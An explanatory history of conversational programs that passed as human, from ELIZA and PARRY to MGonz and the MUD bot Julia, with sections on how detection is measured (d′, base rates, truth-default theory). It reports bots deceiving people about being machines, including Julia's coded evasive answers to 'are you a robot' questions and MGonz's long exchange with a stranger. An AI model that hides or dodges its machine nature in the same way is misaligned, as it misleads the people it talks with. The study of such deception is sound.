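# Undisclosed conversational bots from 1966 to 2026 and what they show about detecting deception

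## What counts as an undisclosed bot, and how detection is measured

An undisclosed bot is a computer program that converses with people who have not been told it is a program. The documented cases begin in 1966 on laboratory teletypes, which were keyboards and printers wired to a shared computer, and continue through early computer networks, dating sites and social media. Since 2020 they have also included language models that join forums and group chats. These models are trained on large amounts of text and compose new replies, whereas earlier programs filled in stored phrases. How often people notice such a program and what gives it away both depend heavily on what one counts as a bot and on what the people had heard beforehand.

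### Bots, labels and false accounts

Whether a bot is undisclosed depends on what the other person knows. A chatbot announced by the label "AI Assistant" above its chat window becomes an undisclosed bot if the label is removed and nothing else changes.

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) distinguish interface indicators (such as a chat label or a recorded preamble on a phone call) from provenance tools (such as watermarks that software can find in a text or a voice recording) and from statements by the model itself. A bot with a watermark but no label still counts as undisclosed here, because a watermark doesn't help a person who does not know to check for it. A bot that admits to being a machine only when asked is harder to classify. Gausen and colleagues favour this behaviour, partly because it leaves role-play undisturbed for users who want it, but the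 bot remains undisclosed to anyone who never thinks to ask. Gausen and colleagues also point out that developers now build conversational AI into phone calls and messaging services, where people may expect a human.

A false account, however, need not involve a program. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) recommends the word "sockpuppet" for a false account that a person runs by hand, and "social bot" for an automated account that behaves like a human user. Around the 2016 US election, journalists and commentators used Russian "trolls" and Russian "bots" interchangeably. But the best-known operation, the Internet Research Agency outside St Petersburg, reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted under made-up profiles. Being good at spotting machines would not have helped anyone detect these accounts, because people were writing the posts.

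In the reverse arrangement, a real person pastes in replies that a language model wrote. This also falls outside the definition, because the person reads the replies and decides what to send. Some accounts fall between these two arrangements, with software running them most of the time and a person occasionally taking control. Researchers have never agreed on how to classify these accounts. *Social Bots* (2017) found definitions that contradict one another, and settled on an umbrella term for both automatic and semi-automatic agents.

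The California Code's *Business and Professions Code* (2024) defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The California Legislature's *CA AB410*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would limit the term to accounts and applications that a reasonable person could believe to be human. It would also include those whose posts are the output of generative AI. This would shift the definition towards machine-written text, although the account itself would still have to be automated.

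### What people know when they talk

Accounts of bots "fooling" people often fail to distinguish three conditions. Unwarned people have no notice that a machine may be present, like somebody answering a message on a dating site. Warned people know that one may be present and often have the job of finding it, as in Alan Turing's imitation game, where a judge questions hidden partners. A third group converses unwarned and is asked about bots only afterwards. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, participants marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". The question itself introduces the idea of a machine, so a participant who answers "AI" may have suspected it during the conversation or only when asked.

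Psychologists call the unsuspecting state the truth-default. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, argues that people presume others are honest without reflecting on it, and that the possibility of deceit usually does not occur to them. Levine considers this sensible, though it lets an occasional deceiver through. Most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct, and a listener who had to vet every sentence could hardly cooperate with anyone.

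People leave the truth-default only when something triggers them to. Levine lists five triggers: an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest-seeming manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from a third party. A strong enough trigger moves a person past a first threshold into suspicion, where they suspend belief and start looking for evidence. They must pass a second, higher threshold to conclude that the other person is lying. If the evidence falls short, they may stay suspicious for a while or return to the default. In these terms, a warning about bots pushes people past the first threshold before the conversation starts. An unwarned person has to become suspicious without that help, and a stranger making small talk shows little apparent motive to lie.

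Levine reports an experiment by David Clare that tested how often people think about deception without being prompted. Participants heard true and false statements, some plausible and some not, face to face or on video. Some judged honesty straight away, while others first wrote down whatever they were thinking. When nobody had yet raised the subject, fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception. The true share could be higher, since people may not write down a passing doubt, but the figure suggests how much suspicion a researcher's question can add.

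A questionnaire can itself make people suspicious, but neutral wording and a comparison group partly address this problem. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* showed some viewers five authentic videos and others four authentic videos and a deepfake, all without a warning, and then asked whether they had found anything "out of the ordinary". The wording does not mention fakery. More usefully, the answers from viewers who saw no deepfake show how often people report something odd when there is nothing to find. A bot study without such a comparison group cannot separate detection from suspicion that the questionnaire created.

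Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* that people who lean towards "honest" are making an informed guess, rather than believing by default as Levine holds. Because the cues in front of them are weak, they rely on what they know of the situation. Laboratory verdicts fit either account, since participants are already thinking about honesty when they give them. Clare's result favours Levine's account for the moments before anyone asks about honesty. If Street is right, knowing that bots are common on a site should shift people's judgments even when nothing in the conversation looks wrong, whereas on Levine's account that knowledge may have no effect until something brings it to mind.

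Levine's theory is about people's assumption that others are honest. Yan and colleagues extend it to identity, proposing that people assume a fluent, responsive conversation partner is human unless something triggers doubt. The extension is reasonable, but the evidence for the original theory comes from people judging other people.

### The benchmark from lie detection

People who are trying to tell lies from truths do only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without special training or aids such as polygraphs. The judges were right 53.98% of the time on average, where coin-flipping would give 50%. They correctly classified 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies, which reflects a tendency to believe others that persists even when the whole task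 is to detect lies. Levine's online summary, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, describes the same tendency in an early experiment that deliberately made people suspicious, in which even the most suspicious group believed more often than not.

The 54% figure shouldn't be read as the expected score for spotting machines. In most of these studies the judge watched a recording, typically 52 seconds long, and only about 9% of the groups of judges were talking with the person they judged, whereas someone chatting with a bot can ask it questions. Having only text may be less of a handicap than expected, since Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference between judging from written transcripts and judging from audio, with or without video.

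More fundamentally, liars and bots leave different traces. A liar is a person who is honest at other times, so the only possible trace is whatever lying does to that person's speech, and most people lie quite well. A bot's timing and vocabulary may differ from a human's in every message, which could make it far easier to catch than a liar if people attend to the right features. But a bot may never say anything false. A program that chats accurately about football misleads its partner only because the partner assumes it is human, so searching its messages for lies would find none.

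### Hits, false alarms and d′

The percentage of correct judgments combines two abilities that should be measured separately, recognizing machines and recognizing humans. The hit rate is the share of machines that a judge correctly calls machines. The false-alarm rate is the share of humans that the judge wrongly calls machines. Neither rate means much without the other, because a judge who calls every partner a bot has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing bots from humans.

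The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Higher proportions give positive values and lower ones negative values. Take an invented judge who catches 70% of machines and wrongly accuses 20% of humans. Since z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, d′ comes to roughly 1.37. A judge who accuses humans and machines equally often scores zero, which is chance, whether the common rate is 5% or 95%. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would send z to infinity, so researchers adjust such scores slightly before converting them.)

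The measure d′ separates the ability to tell machines from humans from the readiness to say "machine". A judge who says "machine" more readily, with 90% hits and 47% false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.36, practically the same as before, because only the amount of evidence the judge demands has changed. This matters for warnings, because a warning can raise the hit rate simply by making people accuse everybody more freely. The pattern is clear in lie detection, where groups that did better on lies tended to do worse on truths (a correlation of −0.53 across the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled). Bond and DePaulo attribute the differences between studies largely to the threshold for saying "lie" rather than to skill. The mean d′ across the studies was 0.24.

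### Why most of the accused may be human

Even when d′ is good, how far to trust an accusation also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts or partners that are machines. Suppose the judge with 70% hits and 20% false alarms looks through 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots. The judge flags 35 of the 50 bots but also 190 of the 950 humans, so only about 16% of the 225 flagged accounts are bots.

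This figure depends a good deal on how cautious the judge is, even when d′ is almost constant. The three hypothetical judges below all assess the same 1,000 accounts.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Bots flagged (of 50) | Humans flagged (of 950) | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 20 | about 48 | about 30% |
| Middling | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 35 | 190 | about 16% |
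| Jumpy | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | 45 | about 447 | about 9% |

Of the three judges, the cautious one is the most likely to be right when calling an account a bot, but misses 30 of the 50 bots. Percentage correct doesn't help in choosing between them. The middling judge classifies 795 of the 1,000 accounts correctly, while someone who called every account human would classify 950 correctly and catch no bots.

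Laboratory tests tend to hide the problem because researchers often use equal numbers of bots and humans. With 500 bots among the 1,000 accounts, the middling judge would flag 350 bots and 100 humans, and 78% of the accusations would be correct, even though the judge's ability to tell bots from humans and threshold for flagging them are the same as before. Even splits are also common in lie-detection research, where 343 of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo saw half lies and half truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data with the consequences of that split in mind. Applying a test score to a real forum therefore requires an estimate of how many bots the forum contains, and usually nobody has a good one.

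### The bots that nobody caught

The historical record can't be used to estimate what share of undisclosed bots came to light, because it includes only bots that somebody exposed or whose makers admitted to them. Twenty known cases could be 80% of 25 bots or 1% of 2,000. Counting the known cases more carefully would not help, because the total number of bots is unknown.

The exposed bots are also unlikely to be typical. Academics publish their experiments, which fraudsters rarely do, large operations leave more evidence than small ones, and recent bots have had less time to be found out. The way deceptions come to light adds another distortion. Sánchez and Masip (2020) summarise earlier research in which people recalled a lie they had detected and explained how. They had typically discovered it long after hearing it, through other people's reports, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict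 with something they already knew, and not from the liar's behaviour. Levine draws the same conclusion, citing a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues. If bots are similar, the fact that one was exposed may be very little evidence of what people could have noticed while talking to it.

The record can show that particular people mistook a particular program for a human, and often how long they believed it and what evidence changed their minds. Detection rates have to come from studies in which researchers placed the bots themselves and so know how many there were. Those rates are specific to the bots, setting and software of each study.

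## Programs mistaken for people at laboratory teletypes, 1966–1980

The first programs that people mistook for human beings matched patterns in typed words. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the best known, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence at a teletype, and the machine typed its answer on the same paper. Weizenbaum (1966) explained ELIZA's rules in full, partly because he expected that an observer who had seen them would think "I could have written that" and stop calling the program intelligent.

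### How ELIZA composed a reply

ELIZA was a general program for rewriting sentences according to rules in a separate file, called a script. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who, in the style of Carl Rogers, mostly repeats patients' own words back to them.

The program scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords and swapped first- and second-person words, so that "my" became "your". The largest script at the time had about 50 keywords. When the program reached a comma or full stop, it kept a single phrase and discarded the rest. If it found several keywords, it used the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for example, "everybody" outranks "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody particular in mind. The program could then ask who that was, which sounds more perceptive than repeating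 the sentence.

Each keyword had a list of decomposition rules, patterns for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. Each rule had its own list of reassembly templates, stock phrases with a gap for one of those parts.

In the input "You are very helpful", the only keyword is "you". The program changes "you" to "I", which produces the ungrammatical "I are very helpful". It tries a rule that looks for "I remind you of", which doesn't match. It then tries a rule that looks for "I are" with any words, or none, on either side. This rule matches and splits the sentence into an empty first part, "I", "are", and "very helpful". The rule's top template is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth part, so the program types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

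The program also records that it has used this template, and the next sentence that fits the rule gets the next template on the list. Weizenbaum's published sample conversation shows this rotation. The user tells the program that it is not very aggressive, and it asks what makes her think so. Two remarks later she types that it is afraid of her, and the same rule produces "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you".

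The program usually answered a sentence without any keyword with a filler such as "Please go on". But whenever it chose "my" as the keyword to respond to, it also composed a spare reply and stored it. Early in the sample conversation, the user types that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she answers a question with the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come here. The program had composed this reply, which reads like a flash of insight, from one of four templates when she first mentioned her boyfriend, and used it because "Bullies" contained no keyword. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) points out that every other reply in the conversation responds only to the remark just before it.

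### Why the therapist role hides ignorance

Weizenbaum picked the psychiatric interview because it allows one party to show almost no knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes a later interview in which Weizenbaum compared this to cocktail party conversation, where people who haven't fully understood a remark can still give a suitable answer.

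Much of the illusion therefore comes from the user. Weizenbaum thought that people protect their picture of a conversation partner, and that a puzzling reply may even improve it, because they assume the partner had some deeper reason for the reply. If the excuses they make for the partner pile up and start to contradict each other, the picture collapses. In Weizenbaum's example, they still believe they are talking to a person, but one less intelligent than they had thought.

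Weizenbaum also helped DOCTOR by telling new users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and always stay in that role. The replies deteriorated quickly if they did not. People who are pretending to talk to a psychiatrist presumably know that they are not talking to one, so most of these conversations are poor evidence of mistaken belief. The 1966 article reports that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but does not give their number or describe what they had heard beforehand.

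Weizenbaum proposed an experiment in which people would believe that a human at another typewriter was answering them. The experimenter would make the script steadily worse to find out when they stopped believing this. According to Shrager, Weizenbaum never used ELIZA for this kind of research. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did run psychological experiments with it. Team ELIZA's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* describes printouts from their subjects, which are the only conversations between real people and the original program that the team knows of. Berry and Ciston (2024) found a March 1965 version of Weizenbaum's famous sample conversation with different wording, and hand-edited papers indicating that somebody tidied the conversation before publication.

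### The vice president at Bolt Beranek and Newman

A better case of mistaken belief comes from Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research and consulting company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Bernie Cosell, a programmer there, read Weizenbaum's article and wrote his own version in the programming language Lisp. Shrager recounts how this copy travelled over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and displaced the original. (ELIZA's many descendants include MGonz, which later talked to strangers on a computer network, and researchers still used ELIZA as a baseline in tests in 2025.)

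Daniel Bobrow, who headed BBN's work on artificial intelligence, wrote in *A Turing Test Passed* that a vice president who sold the company's Telcomp computing service came into the computer room at about nine one Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration. A programmer who had just got a Lisp version of DOCTOR running had left a note on the teletype telling people to type all messages there and end them with a period. Bobrow doesn't name the programmer, but this was very probably Cosell's version. Bobrow had a teletype at home, and the vice president took the note to mean that the two teletypes were connected.

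He typed that he might be able to make some extra sales, and the program asked why he wasn't sure. He said his prospective customers had never seen the system demonstrated, and it asked whether that meant very much to him. He called this ridiculous, and it asked what he meant. When he asked why he couldn't have the computer now, it asked him to say more about his customers. After six replies like these, he typed a request for Bobrow to phone him but left out the period, so the program treated the message as unfinished and typed nothing.

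The vice president thought Bobrow was playing games with him, so he telephoned, woke Bobrow up and asked, "Why are you being so snotty to me?" He angrily read the conversation aloud while Bobrow laughed. Bobrow needed some time to convince him that he had been typing to a computer.

The vice president became suspicious only of Bobrow's attitude, and the silence at the end made him angrier with Bobrow. He learned the truth from outside the conversation, which is how people usually discover lies, according to Sánchez and Masip. The title of Bobrow's account overstates the program's success, because the vice president, unlike a judge in Turing's game, had not been warned that he might be talking to a machine. He had also read a note suggesting that he would be talking to a particular colleague.

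The story is an anecdote told by one side, with no date and no statement from the vice president. It also changed as people passed it on. In *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test*, a message to the online discussion system Usenet, Rapp (1990) gives quite different dialogue, adds a visiting customer and moves the angry complaint to Monday. Rapp's version doesn't mention the missing period, which explains why the program stopped answering. Another contributor, Stephen Smoliar, replied that this was "not quite what happened".

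### The secretary who knew

By Weizenbaum's own account, his secretary was not deceived by his program, though people often cite her as an early victim of a chatbot. In the 1967 article he recalled that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and then asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she turned round and asked him to leave the room.

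Berry and Ciston compare this passage with Weizenbaum's account of the same event in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. There he drew a much darker conclusion, writing that very short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry and Ciston also point out that later writers have confused the secretary with the anonymous "young lady" of the sample conversation, who may have been someone else or a composite of several users.

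The tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than is there is now called the ELIZA effect. IEEE Spectrum credits the name to Weizenbaum, while Berry and Ciston say it came later. IEEE Spectrum also reports that users still felt close to the program after Weizenbaum explained how it worked, which suggests that their attachment did not depend on a mistake about what they were talking to.

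The secretary's request may not show that she thought ELIZA understood her. Smoliar remarked that she would be just as likely to want privacy while talking to her cat. She may have wanted to stop her employer from reading what she typed. The vice president, by contrast, was wrong about who was answering him and felt no attachment.

### PARRY, a program that played the patient

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier software, reversed the roles in his program PARRY, which played a man with paranoia while a human interviewed it. Colby meant it as a theory of how paranoid thinking works, so he wanted to find out whether experts would accept its behaviour as paranoid.

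Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients …* that the interviewer typed one sentence at a time, and PARRY searched it for words and phrases that its rules classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent input included insults ("You are mentally ill"), talk of confinement and physical threats, and even a mention of the Mafia counted as a threat.

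The result changed three numbers, which Colby called affect variables. Insults and talk of confinement raised anger, threats raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly or neutral sentences lowered all three. PARRY then picked a prewritten reply from a list that suited the current levels and the topic. For instance, if anger was high and the other two were moderate, it chose from a list of hostile counterattacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" When it could not match the input, it gave a reply that questioned the interviewer's intentions, continued its topic or changed the subject, any of which is believable from a man with paranoia.

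The program had a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the variables started higher and rose faster, and the replies revealed a delusion about the Mafia. The weak version simulated a patient who was only touchy and suspicious, complaining, for example, about crooked gambling at a racetrack.

### What the psychiatrists noticed

Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, first reported how psychiatrists rated PARRY. Colby gave a fuller account in a draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974). Eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, one of whom was PARRY. Colby's team told them that the teletype was meant to remove cues such as tone of voice, and revealed only after both interviews that one patient might be a computer model. Colby acknowledged in *Validation* that some psychiatrists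 nonetheless suspected the computer of doing more than passing messages along, but he did not give a number or explain what prompted the suspicion.

After every reply, the psychiatrists rated the patient's paranoia from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists, of 105 the team had contacted by post, rated transcripts of the interviews, also without knowing about the program. In the 41 pairs of final ratings, PARRY scored as more paranoid than the human patient in 15, the human scored as more paranoid in 20, and the two tied in 6. Transcripts from patients without paranoia almost always scored zero, so the teletype alone did not make everyone look paranoid.

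Colby took the near-even split as support for the model. But the strong version scored above the patients and the weak version below them, so pooling the two makes PARRY look closer to the patients than either version was. The more convincing result is that the ratings moved in the predicted direction. The judges were rating paranoia, and nobody had asked them whether a patient was human, so the ratings don't give a detection rate.

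The team also recorded the psychiatrists' spoken comments, which are more revealing. When one psychiatrist asked PARRY "How do you mean?", it answered "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. The psychiatrist said the question "didn't work too well". Later PARRY ignored a question about whether it had been avoiding the underworld and said that nobody had any power over gangsters. The same psychiatrist called this a non sequitur, then suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

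Another psychiatrist, who interviewed PARRY first and the human patient second, remarked that the second patient's answers were more appropriate than the first's and "at least" not bizarre. The psychiatrist had noticed a real difference between the program and a person, but interpreted it as a difference between two people.

### When judges had to pick out the machine

Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a human patient, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. They told these judges that one of the two was a computer model and asked them which one. In later tests, Colby's group used a deliberately broken version of PARRY and then let judges conduct the interviews themselves. Judges could score 50% by guessing in all of these tests.

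| Judges who answered | What they judged | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 41 psychiatrists | Posted transcripts of PARRY and a patient | 21 (51%) |
| 67 computer scientists | Posted transcripts of PARRY and a patient | 32 (48%) |
| 69 psychiatrists | Posted transcripts of a PARRY giving random replies and a patient | 34 (49%) |
| 10 psychiatrists | Their own interviews with PARRY and a patient | 5 (50%) |

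A judge who chose wrongly both missed the machine and mistook the human for one, so these scores put d′ near zero. In the mailed tests, though, the judges were reading interviews by psychiatrists who had not been told that one patient was a machine. Colby and Hilf withheld this to avoid "irrelevant questions", which are the questions most likely to expose a program. They conceded that the 1971 model would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could question it themselves.

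The test with ten psychiatrists, which Rapp summarises from a 1981 article by Colby, came closer to that standard. Each psychiatrist interviewed PARRY and a real patient over a terminal, in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes a few days apart, and judged after every exchange whether the patient was human. Five of the ten identified PARRY correctly. With so few judges, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, so it doesn't show that psychiatrists in general were guessing.

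The early tests also gave PARRY help it would not have had outside the laboratory. Sylvia Weber, a member of Colby's team, read the interviewers' messages and retyped any that contained spelling mistakes, because even a slight error could disrupt the program. She did not change PARRY's replies. The teletype system held back each message until it was complete, which hid anything odd in PARRY's typing rhythm. The first experiment compared PARRY with only three patients, all men, one of whom took part six times. Colby typed for patients who could not do it themselves.

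### Human explanations for a program's faults

The best evidence on why these programs passed as people comes from a version of PARRY that replied at random. It used PARRY's usual sentences but ignored what the interviewer typed, and psychiatrists who read its transcripts could not tell it from a patient. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, concluded that asking people to pick out the machine was too coarse a test.

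Psychiatrists did notice the faults. When Colby and Hilf asked them to rate the replies on particular qualities, the random version of PARRY scored 4.89 for bizarreness, against 2.38 for the patients, and much higher than the patients for failing to understand what the interviewer had typed. The ordinary PARRY also scored worse than the patients on both. But a psychiatric patient may well give strange answers, so strangeness did not point to a machine.

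The same thing had happened at BBN, where no illness was involved. Evasive colleagues are irritating but familiar, and the vice president had probably never heard of a program that could chat. If Street is right that people make informed guesses, the vice president's guess that he was talking to Bobrow was a good one. DOCTOR's users could excuse odd replies even more easily, because therapists are supposed to answer questions with questions. In Levine's terms, an odd reply can move someone from the truth-default to suspicion, but the person still has to consider that they might be talking to a machine.

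This explanation fits the cases well, but none of these researchers tested it directly. The experiment with the random PARRY made the program worse without changing the setting. A direct test would use the same program in a different setting, for example by presenting PARRY's replies as those of a hotel clerk, who would have much less excuse for changing the subject to gangsters.

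## Chatbots among strangers on early computer networks, 1984–2002

By the 1980s, networks linked computers at universities and companies around the world. Conversational programs had hardly advanced since ELIZA, and some were simpler, but they could now exchange messages with strangers who knew nothing about the programs' authors and were there to talk to other people.

### Mark V. Shaney on Usenet

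In 1984 a contributor called Mark V. Shaney began posting in net.singles, a Usenet group about dating and relationships. Mark was a program that Bruce Ellis wrote with his colleague Rob Pike at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, using an idea of Don Mitchell's. A. K. Dewdney explained how it worked in a June 1989 *Scientific American* column, which another user later reposted in Purshottam's Usenet thread *Request for parody of Wm Shakesp. Sonnet 130* (1994).

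The name is a pun on "Markov chain", a sequence in which each new item is picked at random, with odds that depend only on the last few items. The program read other people's posts and counted how often each word followed each pair of neighbouring words. To write a post, it took a pair of words, picked a third at random in proportion to those counts, then repeated the process with the second and third words.

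Suppose that the program had read only one sentence: "I like long walks and I like long films but long walks tire me". Its table would include these rows:

| Last two words | What can come next |
|---|---|
| I like | long (always) |
| like long | walks (1 in 2) or films (1 in 2) |
| long walks | and (1 in 2) or tire (1 in 2) |
| walks tire | me (always) |

Starting from "I like", the program has to add "long". One time in four, it then picks "walks" and "tire" and ends up with "I like long walks tire me". Every run of three words in this sentence also occurs in the original, but the whole makes no sense because the program chooses "tire" based only on "long walks", not on the earlier "I like".

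The real program had much more text to draw on. It also treated punctuation as part of the neighbouring word, so its sentences started and stopped in plausible places. Dewdney estimated that about half of them were grammatical. One post included "I spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt". Presumably one person in the group had written about spending an evening with someone and another about taking a claim with a grain of salt, and the program switched from one to the other after "with a".

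The program borrowed its words from net.singles, so its posts were at least on topic. According to Dewdney, some serious users sensed satire and angrily demanded that someone "pull the plug", while others asked, almost admiringly, whether this was a secret artificial intelligence project. These readers had evidently guessed that a machine was involved. Dewdney says only that a few "may even have thought" Mark was a real and very troubled person.

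Pike (2025), *Mark V Shaney*, a message to a mailing list on the history of the Unix operating system, gives slightly better evidence that someone mistook Mark for a person. A story had gone round that one reader was angry enough to drive from the Midwest to Bell Labs to confront Mark. Pike suggested that this was a garbled account of a dinner invitation. Pike recalled that some net.singles readers were arranging a dinner at a conference of USENIX, an association of Unix users, and someone asked whether Mark was attending and would like to join them. A notice by Mallison (1985), *net.singles party in Portland*, describes plans for a gathering on 11 June 1985, possibly with dinner, but nothing shows that it was the same occasion. The invitation could also have been a joke, and Pike was recalling it some forty years later.

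Shaney was easy to overlook because it posted to a whole group, and a reader who found a post baffling could skip to the next one. A program that replied to one person at a time had to respond to that person's questions without revealing that it was a program.

### MGonz and the stranger from Iowa

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, a computer science student at University College Dublin, wrote a rude version of ELIZA. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) explains that it used ELIZA's kind of pattern matching but replaced the therapist's phrases with insults, nosy questions and occasional flattery. If a user typed a sentence beginning "You are", the program chose from seven replies that repeated the rest of the sentence, some of them denials and others sneers. It answered any sentence beginning "I love" with "ahh thats nice". It had no memory, so unlike ELIZA it could not return to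 something the user had mentioned earlier.

Other students enjoyed it, but they knew it was a program. To reach people who didn't, Humphrys used BITNET, a network that connected universities. After logging out, a BITNET user in Dublin could leave a program called CHATDISC running to store incoming messages and send automatic replies such as "Back in 2 hours". In February 1989 Humphrys altered his copy so that it passed each message to the rude program, now renamed MGonz, and sent back MGonz's reply from his own account.

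Most of his friends had already heard about it. A number of friends and strangers who hadn't heard about it encountered it that March and April and "backed off immediately".

On 2 May 1989, somebody at Drake University in Iowa began a conversation with MGonz that lasted an hour and a half. Humphrys never found out who he was, but thought they might have met in BITNET's chat rooms. The stranger called MGonz "Mark", so he believed he was arguing with the owner of the account. The conversation soon turned to abuse and sexual boasting. MGonz had stock questions about people's sex lives and stock expressions of disbelief. The stranger kept defending himself against these, and at one point admitted that he had exaggerated.

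He noticed the repetition early and complained about it often. He quoted the repeated phrases back and asked whether two people were using the account. He asked whether the "silly sayings" were on some sort of control, and then typed, "you sound like a goddamn robot that repeats everything". But he decided that Mark was a slow typist who had stored his favourite phrases on what Humphrys calls "hot-keys" and only occasionally typed something himself.

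Luck helped to sustain this theory. When the stranger demanded something new, MGonz replied that Paris is a beautiful city, because "new" was on its list of words to do with holidays, and the stranger remarked that Mark had finally said something different. When he asked about two people sharing the account, his question contained the word "there", which was on a list of sexual words. MGonz therefore responded by asking about his sex life, which became the subject of much of the conversation. The program also contained several lines identifying it as a computer, but none of them happened to come up.

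The hot-key theory was quite a good one, although Humphrys calls it "fantastic". It explained both the repetition and the exceptions. It was also technically possible, since Humphrys could watch MGonz's conversations from a second computer and slip in replies of his own. He had sent one friend some ambiguous messages this way, and the friend, who could see that Humphrys had logged out, asked whether he was talking to a ghost. The stranger in Iowa could not tell a program from a person who mostly pressed buttons, and as far as anyone knows, he never learned which one he had been talking to.

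### Surprise, privacy and anger

Humphrys thought MGonz succeeded mainly because nobody sending a personal message expected a program to answer. He thought privacy also helped, since people are more guarded about their sex lives when others can read what they type, and that anger or arousal kept people from noticing what they otherwise would have. Programming skill mattered much less, in his view. Some of his classmates had written versions with memory and better sentence analysis, but gave them the usual bland replies.

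Humphrys argued that surprise was important because long conversations "just don't happen when the user knows it is a machine". Friends who knew in advance messed about for a while and got bored. When other programmers put versions of MGonz on the web, where visitors could see that they were using a chatbot, one visitor typed three times that it was "simply responding to stimuli" and then called it a defective program. A newspaper columnist called it a rude robot.

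The difference is striking, but it rests on a single long conversation. What people had been told was also not the only difference, since the friends knew Humphrys and the web visitors had come to look at a chatbot, unlike the man in Iowa. Surprise alone did not keep people talking, because the unwarned people who reached MGonz in the spring left after a line or two.

The role of anger is harder to judge. Someone who believes a man called Mark is insulting him has reason to be angry, so the anger may have partly resulted from mistaking the program for a person. The vice president at BBN was likewise furious because he took DOCTOR for his colleague Bobrow. But some web visitors let MGonz provoke them even though they knew it was a program, so the anger doesn't depend entirely on that mistake.

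Humphrys concedes that whether the conversation passed Turing's test, as his chapter's title claims, depends on how one defines the rules. He also came to think that passing hardly mattered, because a program with no understanding could do it.

### Julia, a program with a job

Julia was a regular presence in a community, whereas MGonz talked only to people who happened to write to one student. Michael Mauldin, of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote Julia for TinyMUD, a type of MUD (a text-based world where many players at once move between described rooms and type to each other). Julia had been running on the network since 8 January 1990. In *What's an Agent, Anyway?*, a study from about 1993, Foner used it as the main example of what a software agent could be.

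Foner explains that Julia connected to a MUD over the network just as a human player did, and its name appeared in the same list of players. It kept a map, recorded who had been around and when, and could give directions. As a beginner, Foner relied on it to get around a world that had 1,605 rooms by Julia's count. Many regular players talked to Julia even though they knew it was a program.

Julia's method was not much more complicated than ELIZA's. In *A peek at Julia's implementation*, Foner prints some code that Julia shared with Colin, a related program. The code searched a message for certain strings of letters with any text between them. If "are", "you" and "robot" appeared in that order, the program treated the message as a question about whether it was a machine and chose at random from a small set of evasive answers. It did the same for "computer", "program" and several other words.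 This worked most of the time because Mauldin had thought of so many common remarks and grouped them sensibly.

When a message matched none of its patterns, Julia often gave an excuse a person might give, such as "Could you say that again, it scrolled off my screen." At other times it talked about ice hockey, its assigned topic in a contest where judges tried to tell programs from people.

The bot Julia was surprisingly easy to expose. Anyone who asked how much memory it used got a breakdown in bytes. But Foner remarks that such questions may be obvious only to someone who already knows Julia is a bot.

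### Barry's thirteen days

A player whom Mauldin renamed Barry spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to start a romance with the program Julia. Foner's chapter *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* reproduces Mauldin's log, which covers about half of what the two typed. Mauldin left out the cruder advances and did not adjust Julia's answers to suit Barry.

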